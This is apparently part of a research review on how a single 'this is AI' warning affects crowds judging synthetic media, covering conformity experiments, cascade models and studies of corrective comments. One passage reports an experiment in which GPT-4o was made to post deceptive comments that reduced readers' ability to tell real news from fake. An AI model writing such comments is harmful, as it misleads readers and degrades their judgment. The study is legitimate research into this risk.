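A dissenter has a harder time persuading the others if they think the dissenter may be mistaken. In 1984, Gabriel Mugny ran a version of Asch's task in which a minority didn't change people's open answers but did shift their judgments on an indirect measure. He then repeated it after telling participants that the task involved optical illusions and using a ruler to show that lines which looked different were the same length. Once people believed their eyes could mislead them, they trusted the larger group. Butera and colleagues report that the majority influenced both the open answers and the indirect measure, while the minority influenced neither.

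Viewers who know how good deepfakes have become are in a similar position, and Mugny's result suggests that they would side with the crowd. An important difference is that knowing appearances deceive gives these viewers a reason to believe someone who says a realistic video is fake, and to doubt everyone who accepted it at first sight. In a related hypothesis that they did not test, Deutsch and Gerard argued that people who realize a task is hard for everyone should have no more confidence in another person's judgment than in their own. Agreement among several people could still count as evidence, but only if they had judged separately.

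A dissenter can sometimes make a hard question easy by giving a reason others can check, as the commenter who compared the monkeys' tails did. The viewer is then much closer to the position of Asch's subjects, who could see the answer for themselves.

Tone may matter as well. In other experiments by Mugny, minorities that declared themselves "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position generally had less direct influence than those that were "rather" in favour of it. A few studies found that people moved away from a minority that seemed dogmatic. These minorities were political groups such as environmentalists and antimilitarists, so the findings apply only tentatively to a six-word comment. Experiments with corrective comments provide more direct evidence of how such a comment affects readers' beliefs.

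### Human and artificial sources

Some warnings repeat an AI system's verdict, and some commenters in the crowd may be bots. Recent experiments have compared how much people follow human and artificial sources, but none tested a lone warning against a crowd.

In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) asked 60 Americans to play a doctor choosing between two diagnoses. Participants saw one symptom themselves and up to three diagnoses from human or AI clinicians. Participants knew that each piece of evidence was right two-thirds of the time. The researchers estimated how heavily participants weighed each source on the log-odds scale, where 1 is the weight that Bayes' rule prescribes. Participants gave the symptom a weight of 1.41, a human's diagnosis 1.00 and an AI's 0.87.

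With those weights, an average participant whose symptom conflicted with one human's diagnosis would still be about 57% confident in their own view, when the correct figure was 50%. A second human who agreed with the first would reduce this to about 40%. If readers treat warnings similarly, one warning will often fail to persuade someone who privately thinks the item is real, even when the warner's judgment is as reliable as their own. A second independent warning may be enough to change their mind.

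Zhong and colleagues interpret the preference for human advice as normative influence, because the two kinds of advice were equally accurate. They acknowledge that participants may instead have doubted the AI clinicians' stated accuracy. The preference disappeared in their second study, where the advisers' accuracy varied.

Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026) found the opposite preference in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*. They showed 354 South Koreans identical opinions under either human names or the names and logos of well-known AI services, and participants moved further towards the opinions attributed to AI. The difference was clearest when participants had to count or compare shapes. People who reported more social exclusion conformed less to AI, but no less to humans. Unlike Zhong's participants, Lee, Oh and Jeong's had no information about each source's accuracy, so they had to rely on what they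 already thought of AI. Whether an image is synthetic is also a factual question, so a comment that quotes an AI system's verdict might influence readers more than the commenter's own opinion would. That greater influence would not necessarily be justified, because the models' false-alarm rates differ so much.

People may also follow a fake person in the crowd. Tucciarelli, Vehar and colleagues (2022), in *On the realness of people who do not exist*, showed about 55 participants real and synthetic faces. After each face, participants estimated the number of letters on a screen and saw a guess that supposedly came from that person. They followed synthetic faces as much as real ones. In an unplanned analysis, they stayed closer to the guesses of faces they had earlier judged real, whether or not those faces were real. But the researchers had told them that real people had tried hard to be accurate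 and that an algorithm had picked the synthetic faces' numbers at random, so relying more on faces that seemed real was a sensible strategy and not necessarily a social response.

In a further experiment with 232 people, only some participants learned at the start that some faces were artificial. They followed the guesses less overall than the others did, and they were more likely to copy a guess exactly if they thought the face was real. Among those who did not know, whether a face seemed real made no difference. Telling users that bots may have written some of the birthday wishes could therefore make them less likely to follow the crowd, but it might also make them doubt the stranger who says that the picture is fake.

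## How early judgments lock in and when one warning reopens the question

A crowd can settle on a wrong answer even if nobody in it fears disapproval. Economists showed how in two 1992 papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. In their models, everyone sensibly treats earlier judgments as evidence, so the crowd stops learning after a handful of people have spoken.

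### How a cascade starts

Suppose an item is equally likely to be real or synthetic, and viewers judge it one at a time. Each viewer forms a private impression that is correct with probability *q*, which is above one half, and sees all earlier public judgments but not the impressions behind them. The viewer then calls the item real or fake, aiming only to be right. Each impression shifts the log-odds by *L* = log(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)) toward real or fake, whichever it suggests. At *q* = 0.6, *L* is 0.41.

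*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest case, in which people follow their own impression when the evidence is evenly balanced. The first viewer has only her own impression, so she states it. Suppose it is "real". If the second viewer also thinks the item is real, he says so. If he thinks it is fake, the two impressions cancel out, so he follows his own and says "fake". Either way, his comment reveals what he thought.

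If the first two viewers both said "real", a third who thinks the item is fake has two impressions against her one, so she says "real" too. Because she would have said "real" whatever she thought, her comment gives the fourth viewer no new information. He and everyone after him are in the same position she was. If the first two viewers disagreed, their judgments cancel out and the third relies on her own impression.

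A cascade therefore begins as soon as one side leads by two. Two successive viewers starting from a level tally are both right with probability *q*² and both wrong with probability (1 − *q*)², so the chance that the cascade is wrong is:

(1 − *q*)² ÷ (*q*² + (1 − *q*)²)

The crowd settles on the wrong answer 31% of the time at *q* = 0.6 and 48% of the time at *q* = 0.51. At *q* = 0.6 that is only slightly better than a single viewer, who is wrong 40% of the time. If 101 such viewers had judged separately, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The crowd does worse because, on average, fewer than four people reveal their own impressions before a cascade starts. In this model, the nearly 72,000 comments under the quadruplets' picture could reflect the independent impressions of about four viewers.

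The order of the comments matters as much as their content. If two of the first four viewers think an item is real and two think it is fake, the pair that comments first decides what everyone else says. The rule for ties matters less. In the 1992 paper, people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. This raises the chance of a wrong cascade at *q* = 0.6 from 31% to 37%, because the second "real" sometimes comes from a person who thought "fake".

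The results depend heavily on the assumption that half of all items are fake. If only 20% are, the log-odds favour "real" by 1.39 before anyone has commented. A viewer's own impression shifts them by only 0.41, so a rational viewer would call every item real, and others would learn nothing from the comments. When fakes are uncommon and hard to spot, the crowd is therefore effectively in a cascade before the first comment. With 20% fakes, viewers would need to be more than 80% accurate before their impression alone could lead them to say "fake".

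### What one warning does

In the earlier case, where half the items are fake and *q* = 0.6, two "real" judgments put the public log-odds at 0.81, a 69% chance that the item is real. Readers who understand the process keep their estimate at 69%, no matter how many "real" comments follow.

Now one person posts a warning, and readers count it as one ordinary impression. The public log-odds drop to 0.41, or a 60% chance that the item is real. The warning alone converts nobody, since a reader with no view of their own would still say "real". But if the next viewer thinks the item is fake, their impression exactly balances the public evidence, and they say "fake". Viewers' private impressions now affect what they say again, so the comments start to carry information.

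The crowd may still return to its mistake. If the item is fake, the next viewer recognizes it 60% of the time, which levels the tally, and from there the crowd reaches the right answer 69% of the time. A correct warning therefore leads the crowd to the right answer about 42% of the time. By the same calculation, a mistaken warning overturns a correct crowd 12% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other accuracies, roughly matched to the detection studies in the first section.

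| Accuracy of one viewer | Similar material | Cascade is wrong | Correct warning reverses a wrong cascade | Mistaken warning reverses a correct cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | Difficult AI-generated faces | 48% | 27% | 24% |
| 60% | Everyday scenes on video | 31% | 42% | 12% |
| 75% | Deepfakes of public figures | 10% | 68% | 2.5% |
| 85% | AI portraits | 3% | 82% | 0.5% |

An anonymous warning helps least where crowds are wrong most often. When viewers are barely better than chance at spotting AI-generated content, a mistaken warning that reopens the question does almost as much harm as a correct one does good.

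A warning from someone known to be 90% accurate lowers the public log-odds that the item is real by 2.20, from 0.81 to −1.39, which is an 80% chance that it is fake. Even viewers who think it looks real should now say "fake", so the crowd reverses at once. With these numbers, any warner who is more than about 77% accurate would have this effect if readers know the warner's accuracy. The reversal starts a new cascade, which has a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

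A trusted person can also end the discussion too early. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed that if the first person to speak is slightly better informed than the others, they all copy that person. Everyone from the third person on would be better off if the first were slightly worse informed than the rest, because the second person would then reveal their own impression too.

All of this depends on how readers interpret dissent, which the theory has to assume because a perfectly rational viewer in a cascade never says "fake". In the 1992 paper, readers ignore dissent, and only new public information, such as an independent test result, breaks the cascade. The worked example instead assumes that readers take the warning as a sign that its writer really thought the item was fake, rather than as an error or trolling.

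Even slight doubts about an unknown commenter can keep a single warning from reopening the question. Suppose readers give the warning three-quarters of the normal weight. The public log-odds that the content is real then fall only to 0.51, and a viewer who privately suspects a fake still goes along with the crowd. A second independent warning, given the same weight, lowers the log-odds to 0.20 and reopens the question.

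A commenter can avoid some of this difficulty by giving a reason. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast crowds that see only each other's verdicts with crowds that see the evidence behind them. When people see the evidence, it keeps accumulating and late arrivals are almost always right. Pointing out a flaw gives others a little evidence, and posting the original footage gives them much more. The survey cites a proof by Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen that, in this kind of model, crowds are certain to learn the truth eventually only if there is no limit to how strong an individual's evidence can be.

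### Do people break cascades?

Laboratory versions of the model use coloured or lettered balls instead of pictures. In an experiment by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997), six participants took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters had chosen. Each had privately seen one ball, which pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. In *Fragility of information cascades*, Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2009) recalculated how often people abandoned their own evidence to follow a run of identical guesses. People did so 64% of the time after two such guesses and 80% after five.

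People therefore join cascades later, and check for themselves more often, than the theory predicts. When Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker charged a small fee to see a ball, the theory predicted that only the first person would pay, but many others did too. Both results help a lone warner, since a crowd reveals more evidence when its members still consult their own impressions.

Short experiments leave little time for a cascade to break. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) ran sequences of 20 and 40 guesses and found that cascades formed, collapsed and formed again. In the working-paper version, only 25 of 322 sequences contained a cascade that lasted to the end.

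Their data also support the assumption that dissent is evidence. In 84% of breaks, the person who departed from the crowd had seen a ball that contradicted it. Because the other 16% had not, a break was somewhat weaker evidence than a ball. The judgments that started the cascade were also weaker evidence than a ball, because about 15% of people facing a tie went with the crowd instead of their own ball. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so one break left the next person close to undecided if their own ball also contradicted the crowd, much as in the worked example. More than three-quarters of the guesses made immediately after a break matched the guesser's own ball.

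When a wrong cascade broke and another formed, the new one was correct only about 21% of the time. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues summarise the experiment as finding that most broken wrong cascades gave way to correct ones, but the working paper's figures show the opposite. The "self-correcting" in the title refers to the narrower result that when crowds switched sides, they usually went from wrong to right. Correct cascades switched to wrong ones less than 6% of the time. If each break has an independent 21% chance of correcting the crowd, a wrong cascade needs about three breaks for an even chance of correction.

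Ziegelmeyer and colleagues tested more directly whether a well-informed person will contradict a crowd. In each round of their experiments with 96 students in Strasbourg, nine people guessed in turn, using evidence that was right two-thirds of the time. Seven others watched these guesses and received evidence that was right 80% of the time, making it as strong as two agreeing pieces of the first group's evidence. In theory, the seven should always have followed their own evidence. When it contradicted a cascade, they did so only a third of the time, and only 15% of the time after five or more identical guesses.

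They are the closest laboratory equivalent of a viewer who knows more about synthetic media than the other commenters do, and most of them went along with the crowd. In the second experiment, participants also reported how confident they were. They grew more confident in the crowd's answer with each additional guess, although in a true cascade those guesses add no information.

Giving in was more reasonable than it sounds, because the nine ordinary guessers did not always cascade and their later guesses still carried some information. A rough calculation from how often they followed the run suggests that five identical guesses were worth about as much as one 80% signal. People in real crowds don't always follow either, so a long run of agreement among people who look for themselves deserves more weight than the theory allows. However, a reader of a comment thread cannot tell how many of the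 commenters looked for themselves.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to, because any one person rarely breaks a long run, but a long sequence contains many people. If each has only a 5% chance of dissenting, the chance that at least one of the next 20 does so is 64%. The experiments also differ from Facebook in that participants had to guess and everyone saw every guess in order.

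### How many independent voices a crowd needs

Some people in these experiments ignored the crowd. In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) calculated how many such people would be enough to prevent a permanent mistake. These people, called "revealers", always state their private impression. The others know how common revealers are but not who they are.

If nobody is a revealer, a wrong cascade can last forever. If the share of revealers stays constant, the others can learn the truth, but the revealers keep making mistakes. The best solution is to make revealers rarer as the sequence grows, so that the person in position *t* is a revealer with probability *c* ÷ *t*, where *c* depends on *q*. The chance that someone late in the sequence is wrong then also shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1 ÷ *t*.

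At *q* = 0.6, their formula gives a *c* of about 99. Roughly the first hundred viewers would all state their own impressions. Around the thousandth viewer, one in ten would do so, and around the ten-thousandth, one in a hundred. A thread with 72,000 comments would need about 750 revealers, or 1% of the total. These figures are approximate because the result concerns very long sequences, but they suggest that a large crowd can be accurate even if nearly everyone is following others.

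It works because dissent is more common when the crowd is wrong. At *q* = 0.6, 60% of revealers contradict a wrong cascade and 40% contradict a correct one. After enough revealers have spoken, readers can tell from the number of objections whether the cascade is correct, even though objectors are always outnumbered.

The same reasoning applies to the 3% of comments that called Miskolczi's Facebook pictures fake. That rate is a strong sign that something is wrong if similar but authentic pictures attract such comments 1% of the time, but no sign at all if they also attract 3%. Miskolczi collected only pictures that he judged to be synthetic, so his data don't show how often authentic ones are called fake. Readers who dismiss a few objections because thousands of people disagree are making the wrong comparison, since the strength of the warning depends on how often authentic pictures draw the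 same objections.

In an earlier model by Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch, which Peres and colleagues discuss, wrong cascades still occurred if overconfident people, who put too much weight on their own impressions, paid any attention to the crowd. Revealers have to ignore the crowd completely, like someone who judges an item before opening the comments.

### When everyone sees the same AI verdict

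When a platform adds an AI system's verdict to an item, viewers see both the verdict and the comments of earlier viewers. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the cascade model to this case. The paper is about news stories, but the same mathematics applies to a label indicating whether a picture is AI-generated.

The AI is correct with probability *α*, and each viewer's private impression is correct with probability *q*. If *α* is at least as high as *q*, the first viewer follows the AI whatever their own impression. (Lu and colleagues assume that people side with the public evidence when there is a tie.) That judgment reveals nothing new, so the next viewer also follows the AI, as does every viewer after that. Lu and colleagues call this threshold the "Gateway". Once the AI crosses it, a thousand people may agree with the AI without adding any evidence,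 and an observer who counted theirs as a thousand independent judgments would be far too confident.

Below the threshold, viewers' impressions still affect the outcome. Suppose the AI labels the content "real". If the first viewer agrees, a cascade on "real" begins. If the first viewer disagrees, the evidence tilts slightly towards "fake". A second viewer who thinks "fake" then starts a cascade on "fake", while one who thinks "real" returns the process to where it began. At the start, a cascade that follows the AI therefore needs only one viewer who agrees with it, while a cascade against the AI needs two in a row who disagree.

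This creates a trade-off between preserving the AI's correct verdicts and correcting its mistakes. Below the threshold, the crowd preserves a correct verdict with probability *q* ÷ (1 − *q* + *q*²) and corrects a wrong one with probability *q*² ÷ (1 − *q* + *q*²). At *q* = 0.7, these are 89% and 62%. Above the threshold, the crowd preserves every correct verdict and corrects no wrong ones. If a trusted detector wrongly passes a fake as real, rational viewers who suspect it is fake will not warn anyone.

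Even when the AI is more accurate, a crowd can do better by not deferring to it. With *q* = 0.7 and an AI that is right 80% of the time, a crowd that follows the AI is right 80% of the time, while one that treats its verdict as weak evidence is right about 83% of the time. Following the AI is better only when its accuracy exceeds 84.5%, or about 92% if spreading a falsehood is twice as bad as rejecting a truth.

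The threshold depends on how accurate people *believe* the AI is. In one simulation, a crowd that trusted a 55%-accurate AI too much was right about 55% of the time, compared with about 77% when it gave the AI the proper weight. Trusting a good AI too little only wastes some of the information it provides.

Lu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 480 sequences of 11 people judged whether news was true. On their own, people were right about 51.5% of the time, against 75% for the AI. A rational person would have given one AI prediction as much weight as 18 human impressions. Participants instead gave it about half the weight of their own impression, but about 3.5 times the weight of another person's judgment. The latter figure rose to about 6.1 when participants saw the AI prediction before forming an impression.

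Participants varied widely around these averages. About 46% gave their own impression much more weight than the AI's verdict, while about 20% gave the AI's verdict at least as much weight as their own impression. The model could not clearly classify the rest. So most people do not defer to an AI verdict, but a substantial minority may, and their comments then look like independent support for it. These estimates come from a single experiment on headlines, in which people's own judgments were close to guesses, and may be different for images.

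Experiments on health news offer some evidence of this indirect influence. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) showed participants the judgments of earlier readers and of a supposed expert. Accurate AI predictions helped people recognize false stories, but incorrect ones misled them. Part of the AI's effect came through its influence on earlier readers. Participants gave those readers' judgments slightly less weight when most of them agreed with the AI, which suggests that people have some sense that such agreement is not independent.

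Lu and colleagues (2026) also simulate two remedies in crowds of 60 people. In the first, each user sees a prediction from a different AI, and the AIs make their mistakes independently. For a crowd that trusted a strong AI too much, this raised the chance of correcting a wrong prediction from zero to about 97%, without losing correct ones. In the second, an expert reviews items on which the crowd takes unusually long to agree, because crowds take longer to settle when the AI is wrong.

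In a mixed crowd, 40% of people trusted the AI too much. With an AI that was right 85% of the time, independent predictions raised the crowd's accuracy from 85% to 99% and its chance of correcting an AI mistake from 19% to 99%. Expert review raised that chance only to 31%. The people who followed the AI blindly usually started a cascade before the system detected any slowness, so it called in the expert in just 13% of cases.

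The first remedy depends heavily on the AIs making independent mistakes. Detectors trained on similar data will probably miss many of the same fakes, just as Liang and colleagues' human reviewers did with crisis footage. The 40% share of over-trusting users is also twice what the experiment suggested. The simulations are a good reason not to give everyone the same verdict, but the improvement would probably be much smaller with real detectors.

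### When a correct signal still fails

The worked example assumes that readers know when to stop counting judgments as new evidence. *Learning to Unlearn* (Fedyaeva, Lukyanov and Tollié, 2025) describes "uneducated" people who treat every judgment as fresh evidence, so their confidence rises with each comment.

At *q* = 0.6, each "real" comment would add 0.41 to such a reader's log-odds. A warning from someone known to be 90% accurate would reverse the crowd after four comments and reopen the question after five or six. After seven, it would change nobody's answer. After 20 "real" comments, a reader who then saw the warning would still be more than 99% sure that the item was real. How quickly a warning appears therefore matters far more in a naive crowd than in a rational one, where the 20 comments would carry no more weight than two.

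The Strasbourg students were somewhere in between. If they had given every guess full weight, those with the better evidence would never have contradicted three or more matching guesses in a row, but some did so even after five.

Fedyaeva and colleagues let people pay to become "educated", meaning that they learn how much information earlier judgments contain and may also get better evidence of their own. If education remains worth having, and educated people have at least a minimum chance of contradicting the crowd, someone is certain to break a wrong cascade eventually. A small subsidy for education can make the cascade break much sooner.

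The second condition is hard to meet. In the worked example, an educated reader knows that thousands of comments contain only two independent impressions, but those two still outweigh the reader's own. To contradict the crowd, the reader must also be better at judging the item, with an accuracy above about 69%. A lesson about herd behaviour would not be enough without some skill at spotting fakes. A break may not last, because uneducated readers who arrive later will weigh one dissenting comment against the whole run of earlier ones. The paper is purely theoretical, and it is uncertain how much actual training would change how people read comment threads.

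Correction can also fail among people who keep revising their opinions. In *Network imitation sustains misinformation despite a corrective factual field*, Niu (2026) represents each opinion as a direction, like a compass needle. The facts, the person's original opinion and the opinions of their neighbours in a network all pull on it. The facts pull harder than the original opinion, so anyone not influenced by neighbours ends up on the factual side.

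In one example, 12 people form a ring and each imitates the two beside them. Eight start on the wrong side. Without imitation, all eight correct themselves. With strong imitation, six do, but the other two stay wrong permanently because imitation outweighs the continuing influence of the facts. Having everyone on the factual side would be better and also stable, but the group never reaches that arrangement.

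Such failures were fairly uncommon in Niu's simulations. With the same strength of original opinions and imitation, two of eight random starting patterns left at least one person wrong. When each person had only a 10% chance of starting on the wrong side, nobody stayed wrong in any simulation where the facts outweighed original opinions. A correction may therefore succeed if it comes early enough to keep most people from being misled, even if it would fail later.

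The ring may be a poor model of an argument about one picture. The trap requires a range of opinions between right and wrong, and "real or fake" seems to allow only two answers, although some people take intermediate positions, such as the TikTok commenters who accused a deepfaked politician of staging the scene. Niu also found that a stable error could become unstable if opinions could vary in one more direction, so the result depends on how the model represents opinions.

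Evidence suggests that popular mistakes often fade. Van de Rijt's *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* reanalysed experiments in which people saw information that at first heavily favoured inferior options. In every one, the better options gained popularity over time. This is encouraging for crude fakes, which people usually recognise when they look again, but it offers little hope for the matched ChatGPT faces, which people judged correctly only 43% of the time. When people's own impressions are wrong more often than right, a warning that only persuades them to look again will tend to lead them back to the same mistake.

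## What a single corrective comment does to readers' beliefs

A warning may lead readers to look at a picture again, or they may take the commenter's word for it. Many experiments have measured how much people trust a stranger's objection, but most concern false news claims rather than synthetic images. Participants read a mock social media feed in which somebody objects to a post, then rate the post's accuracy. The results are a reasonable guide to how much weight readers give one objection, but a poorer guide when a crowd disagrees with it, because few of the feeds include that disagreement.

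### One user, two users or an expert

Communication researchers Emily Vraga and Leticia Bode tested ways to correct a rumour that genetically modified mosquitoes had caused the Zika outbreak. In a small experiment with 136 students, two users replied to a Facebook post of the rumour with links to pages that debunked it. Students who saw this exchange rated their belief in the rumour at 3.62 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.07 among students whose feed did not mention Zika. When Facebook's algorithm seemed to supply the same pages as "related stories", the average was almost the same, at 3.60.

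The links apparently mattered. In another experiment with mock Facebook and Twitter feeds, Vraga and Bode found that users' replies reduced belief only if the replies cited a source. This finding is somewhat fragile, since the effect was no longer significant in a further analysis of about 100 participants. Vraga and Bode attribute this to the smaller sample.

In *Using Expert Sources to Correct Health Misinformation in Social Media*, Vraga and Bode (2018) then tested whether one reply was enough. On a mock Twitter feed, a stranger shared the rumour as a *USA Today* story. Replies saying it was false came from another user, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or from both. The experiment had 1,384 participants, and all the replies contained the same information, according to the Institute for PR's *Using expert sources to correct health misinformation in social media*.

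In *Expert organizations can be effective in correcting health misinformation on social media*, Vraga (2017) found that one user's reply did not reduce belief in a rumour, but the CDC's reply did. Belief fell further when the user replied first and the CDC second. The reverse order did not help, and a user who repeated the CDC's correction confused some students who had not believed the rumour.

The single user's correction may still have helped. Students who saw the rumour and one correction ended up about as misinformed as students in the comparison group, whose feed did not mention Zika. If the rumour alone would have raised belief, the correction may have offset that increase. Vraga describes no group that saw the rumour uncorrected, so we can't tell whether it did.

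"It's AI y'all" is even weaker than the reply that failed in this experiment, because it cites no source. But the experiment also suggests that a comment with no measurable effect on its own can help when a second one follows it.

### Larger experiments in five countries

Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of the Crowd*, report much larger experiments with 1,944 people in the UK, 2,467 in Italy and 2,210 in Germany. Each person rated nine posts on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and 5G. Some posts appeared without comments. Others had at least one comment that objected to the post and one that did not, and the researchers varied the number of objections, their likes and whether they included a link. The book's more than 170,000 observations are individual ratings, because each participant answered three questions about every post.

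The table shows how much the comments changed a post's perceived accuracy on a four-point scale, compared with the same post without comments.

| Country | Objections beneath the post | False posts | True posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | One, with few likes | −0.10 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| UK | One, with 100 to 200 likes | −0.13 | −0.17 |
| UK | One, with many likes and a link | −0.11 | −0.10 |
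| Italy | One | not significant | −0.08 |
| Italy | Several | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Italy | One, with a link | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Germany | One | −0.10 | not tested |
| Germany | Several | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Germany | Several, one with a link | −0.16 | −0.13 |

Objections to false posts slightly lowered belief in eight of the nine comparisons. A drop of 0.10 would result if one reader in ten lowered their rating by one step and the other nine kept theirs the same. Extra likes, extra objections and links made no consistent difference.

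Some of this caution is reasonable. Suppose both commenters are as reliable as the good warner in the first section's worked example, who flags 70% of fakes and 20% of real items. The objection then has a likelihood ratio of 3.5 and the supportive comment has one of 0.375, for a combined ratio of about 1.3. A reader who was 50% sure that the post was true should drop to about 43%, which is a fall of 0.2 points if the ends of the four-point scale stand for 0% and 100%. By this rough calculation, readers moved about half as far as the comments justified.

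In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) removed the supportive comment. They showed nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false, to 1,000 people in each of Brazil, India and the UK. Some participants also saw short comments debunking four of the false posts, with or without a link to a news organisation's fact-check.

Comments without a link lowered perceived accuracy by 0.08 in Brazil, 0.08 in India and 0.01 in the UK, again on a four-point scale (0 to 3). Comments with a link lowered it by 0.10, 0.16 and 0.07. Only the 0.16 drop was statistically significant. British participants barely believed the false posts in the first place, rating them about 0.85 on average, so the comments could not lower belief much. A comment could lower belief more when a synthetic video is convincing.

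Stöckel and colleagues conclude that corrections work, while Altay and colleagues conclude that their effects are small. Their estimates are similar, and much of the disagreement comes from precision. Stöckel's team collected more ratings and compared each person's answers with and without comments, so its margins of error were less than half as wide as Altay's. When Altay and colleagues reanalysed their data with a different statistical method, the effects stayed the same size but three of the Brazilian ones became significant. The two studies suggest that one stranger's objection usually has a real effect, but one too small to change most readers' minds.

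These experiments also cast doubt on the idea that a correction needs a source. Across the three countries, links to fact-checks added only 0.05 points, which could be due to chance. Participants could see each fact-check's title and publisher in Facebook's preview, but they could not open the link. None of the experiments tested a warning that links to a video's original footage, which readers could compare with the fake themselves.

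Altay and colleagues also found that corrections did not significantly change how people judged uncorrected posts, whether false or true. This counts against the hope, based on research on minority influence, that a reader who ignores one warning will be more suspicious of the next picture. But participants rated the posts within a few minutes, and minority influence often appears only after a delay.

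### Comments that are wrong

A miscorrection is a comment or note that wrongly calls true or authentic content false or AI-generated. Miscorrections lowered belief in true posts (last column of the table) about as much as correct objections lowered belief in false posts, and the difference was not significant.

A miscorrection can be a single word, as in one of the German examples, where the comment "Fearmongering" appeared beneath a true report by *tagesschau*, a leading German news broadcast, about record melting. Stöckel and colleagues tested whether the logos of established outlets would protect true posts. Several miscorrections lowered belief by 0.10 when the post had a logo and by 0.14 when it had none. Both figures come from comparisons with uncommented posts that had no logo, so if a logo makes a post more believable, the comments lowered belief in the posts with logos by more than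 0.10.

If readers respond equally to right and wrong objections, then the benefit of warnings depends entirely on who gives them. Discernment is how much more a person believes true or real items than false or synthetic ones. Suppose that one commenter looks at every item and objects whenever it seems fake, and that each objection lowers belief by *d*. The average change in readers' discernment is then:

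*d* × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Chen and Goh's participants flagged 72% of deepfakes and 21% of real clips. If *d* is 0.10, warnings from these participants would improve discernment by about 0.05 points. Warnings from Kramer's participants, who flagged more real faces than synthetic ones, would reduce discernment by about 0.02 points. More persuasive comments would increase both the benefit and the harm.

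Vraga and Bode, in *Correcting What's True*, also found that readers treated right and wrong objections alike. They chose two stories that people had rated about equally implausible. One falsely reported that fluoride in drinking water lowers intelligence, and the other correctly reported that a tick bite can make people allergic to red meat. The analysis covered 682 students, who each saw one story and two replies that called it either true or false. Students believed the story less when the replies called it false, and whether it was true made no difference.

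The replies in that experiment linked to fact-checks whose headlines did not give the answer, so a commenter could cite the same page for either conclusion. Just after viewing the feed, only 41% of students could say which position the replies had taken, but the replies had still influenced the students' beliefs.

In half of the experiment's versions, the person who shared the story called it bogus, but this did not reduce belief in it. About a third of the students who saw such a post thought the person had called the story true. A user who reposts an AI-generated video with the caption "this is fake" may therefore spread the video more effectively than the warning.

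It is unclear why short, unsupported objections work. Stöckel and colleagues doubt that readers were conforming to other commenters, because additional objections had no consistent extra effect, and people who are easily influenced by others did not respond more strongly and, in the UK, responded less. People who score well on tests of careful thinking were not consistently more affected either, so close study of the comments probably does not explain the effect.

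The researchers favour a recency effect, in which people give more weight to whatever they read last. But in the two German examples in the book, a supportive comment appears below the miscorrection, so someone reading down the page would see the supportive comment last. An explanation from Nicolas Anspach and Taylor Carlson, which the researchers also discuss, fits at least as well. They suggest that when a comment contradicts a post, readers become less sure of both. The experiments never varied the order of post and comments, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

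In a thread of thousands of comments, the next few birthday wishes would soon wipe out the effect of a warning if readers are swayed by the most recent comments. But if any visible disagreement makes readers doubt a post, a warning could keep some of its effect for as long as people can see it.

### A correct voice among wrong ones

In *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*, Lu, Lim and Yin (2025) created conditions closer to those of a thread in which most people are wrong. They asked 176 Americans to judge whether political news stories were real or fake. The stories were hard to judge, and people judging alone were usually right 50% to 70% of the time.

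One group saw three comments by other people under each story. A second group saw the same three plus three from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which always argued against the truth. For the third group, GPT-4o instead replied to each human comment, contradicting those that were right and agreeing with those that were wrong. Participants believed they were reviewing the news alongside other online workers.

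Accuracy fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation in both groups that saw AI-written text. Discernment fell by 0.61 standard deviations with the comments and 0.73 with the replies. The discernment figures are larger partly because they combine all of a participant's judgments, which reduces random variation. Participants also became less willing to share real news, especially after seeing the extra comments, but no less willing to share fake news. Accuracy fell mainly for stories that conflicted with the participant's own politics, where participants may have wanted to believe the false comments.

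In many of these threads, correct comments must have been outnumbered. If each human comment had a 60% chance of being right, about 29% of the threads with added comments would have contained one correct comment and five wrong ones, and another 43% would have contained two correct and four wrong. The correct comments did not keep readers as accurate as they had been without the AI's contributions.

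The correct comments may still have helped. To measure the effect of one correct comment, researchers would have to compare a wrong crowd that includes it with a wrong crowd that does not, and Lu and colleagues had no group in which everyone was wrong by design. They also changed the number of comments and the balance of opinion at the same time. The third group's threads resemble threads in which other users dispute a warning, but the published results do not give separate figures for the stories that a human had correctly called fake.

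No published experiment appears to have directly tested a lone warning. To do so, researchers would need to put one correct "this is AI" comment under a synthetic image or video, alongside varying numbers of commenters who all treat the item as real. They would also need to put the same warning under real items, because a comment that lowers belief in everything does not help readers tell real items from synthetic ones.

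Such an experiment would show whether readers treat every comment as new evidence or give 20 endorsements no more weight than two, as they should in a cascade. In Asch's experiments, majorities of more than three people had little additional influence, but his task was easy, so that result may not apply to a convincing fake.

### Corrections to AI-generated images

Readers can recognize that an image is fake without rejecting the claim it illustrates. The claim may even be true, as when someone posts an AI-generated picture of a flood with an accurate report that a town is under water. Readers who accept that the picture is fake and the claim is false may still feel the fear or dislike that the post created. Experiments on synthetic visuals have measured these outcomes separately, but they have mostly tested official-looking notices rather than comments.

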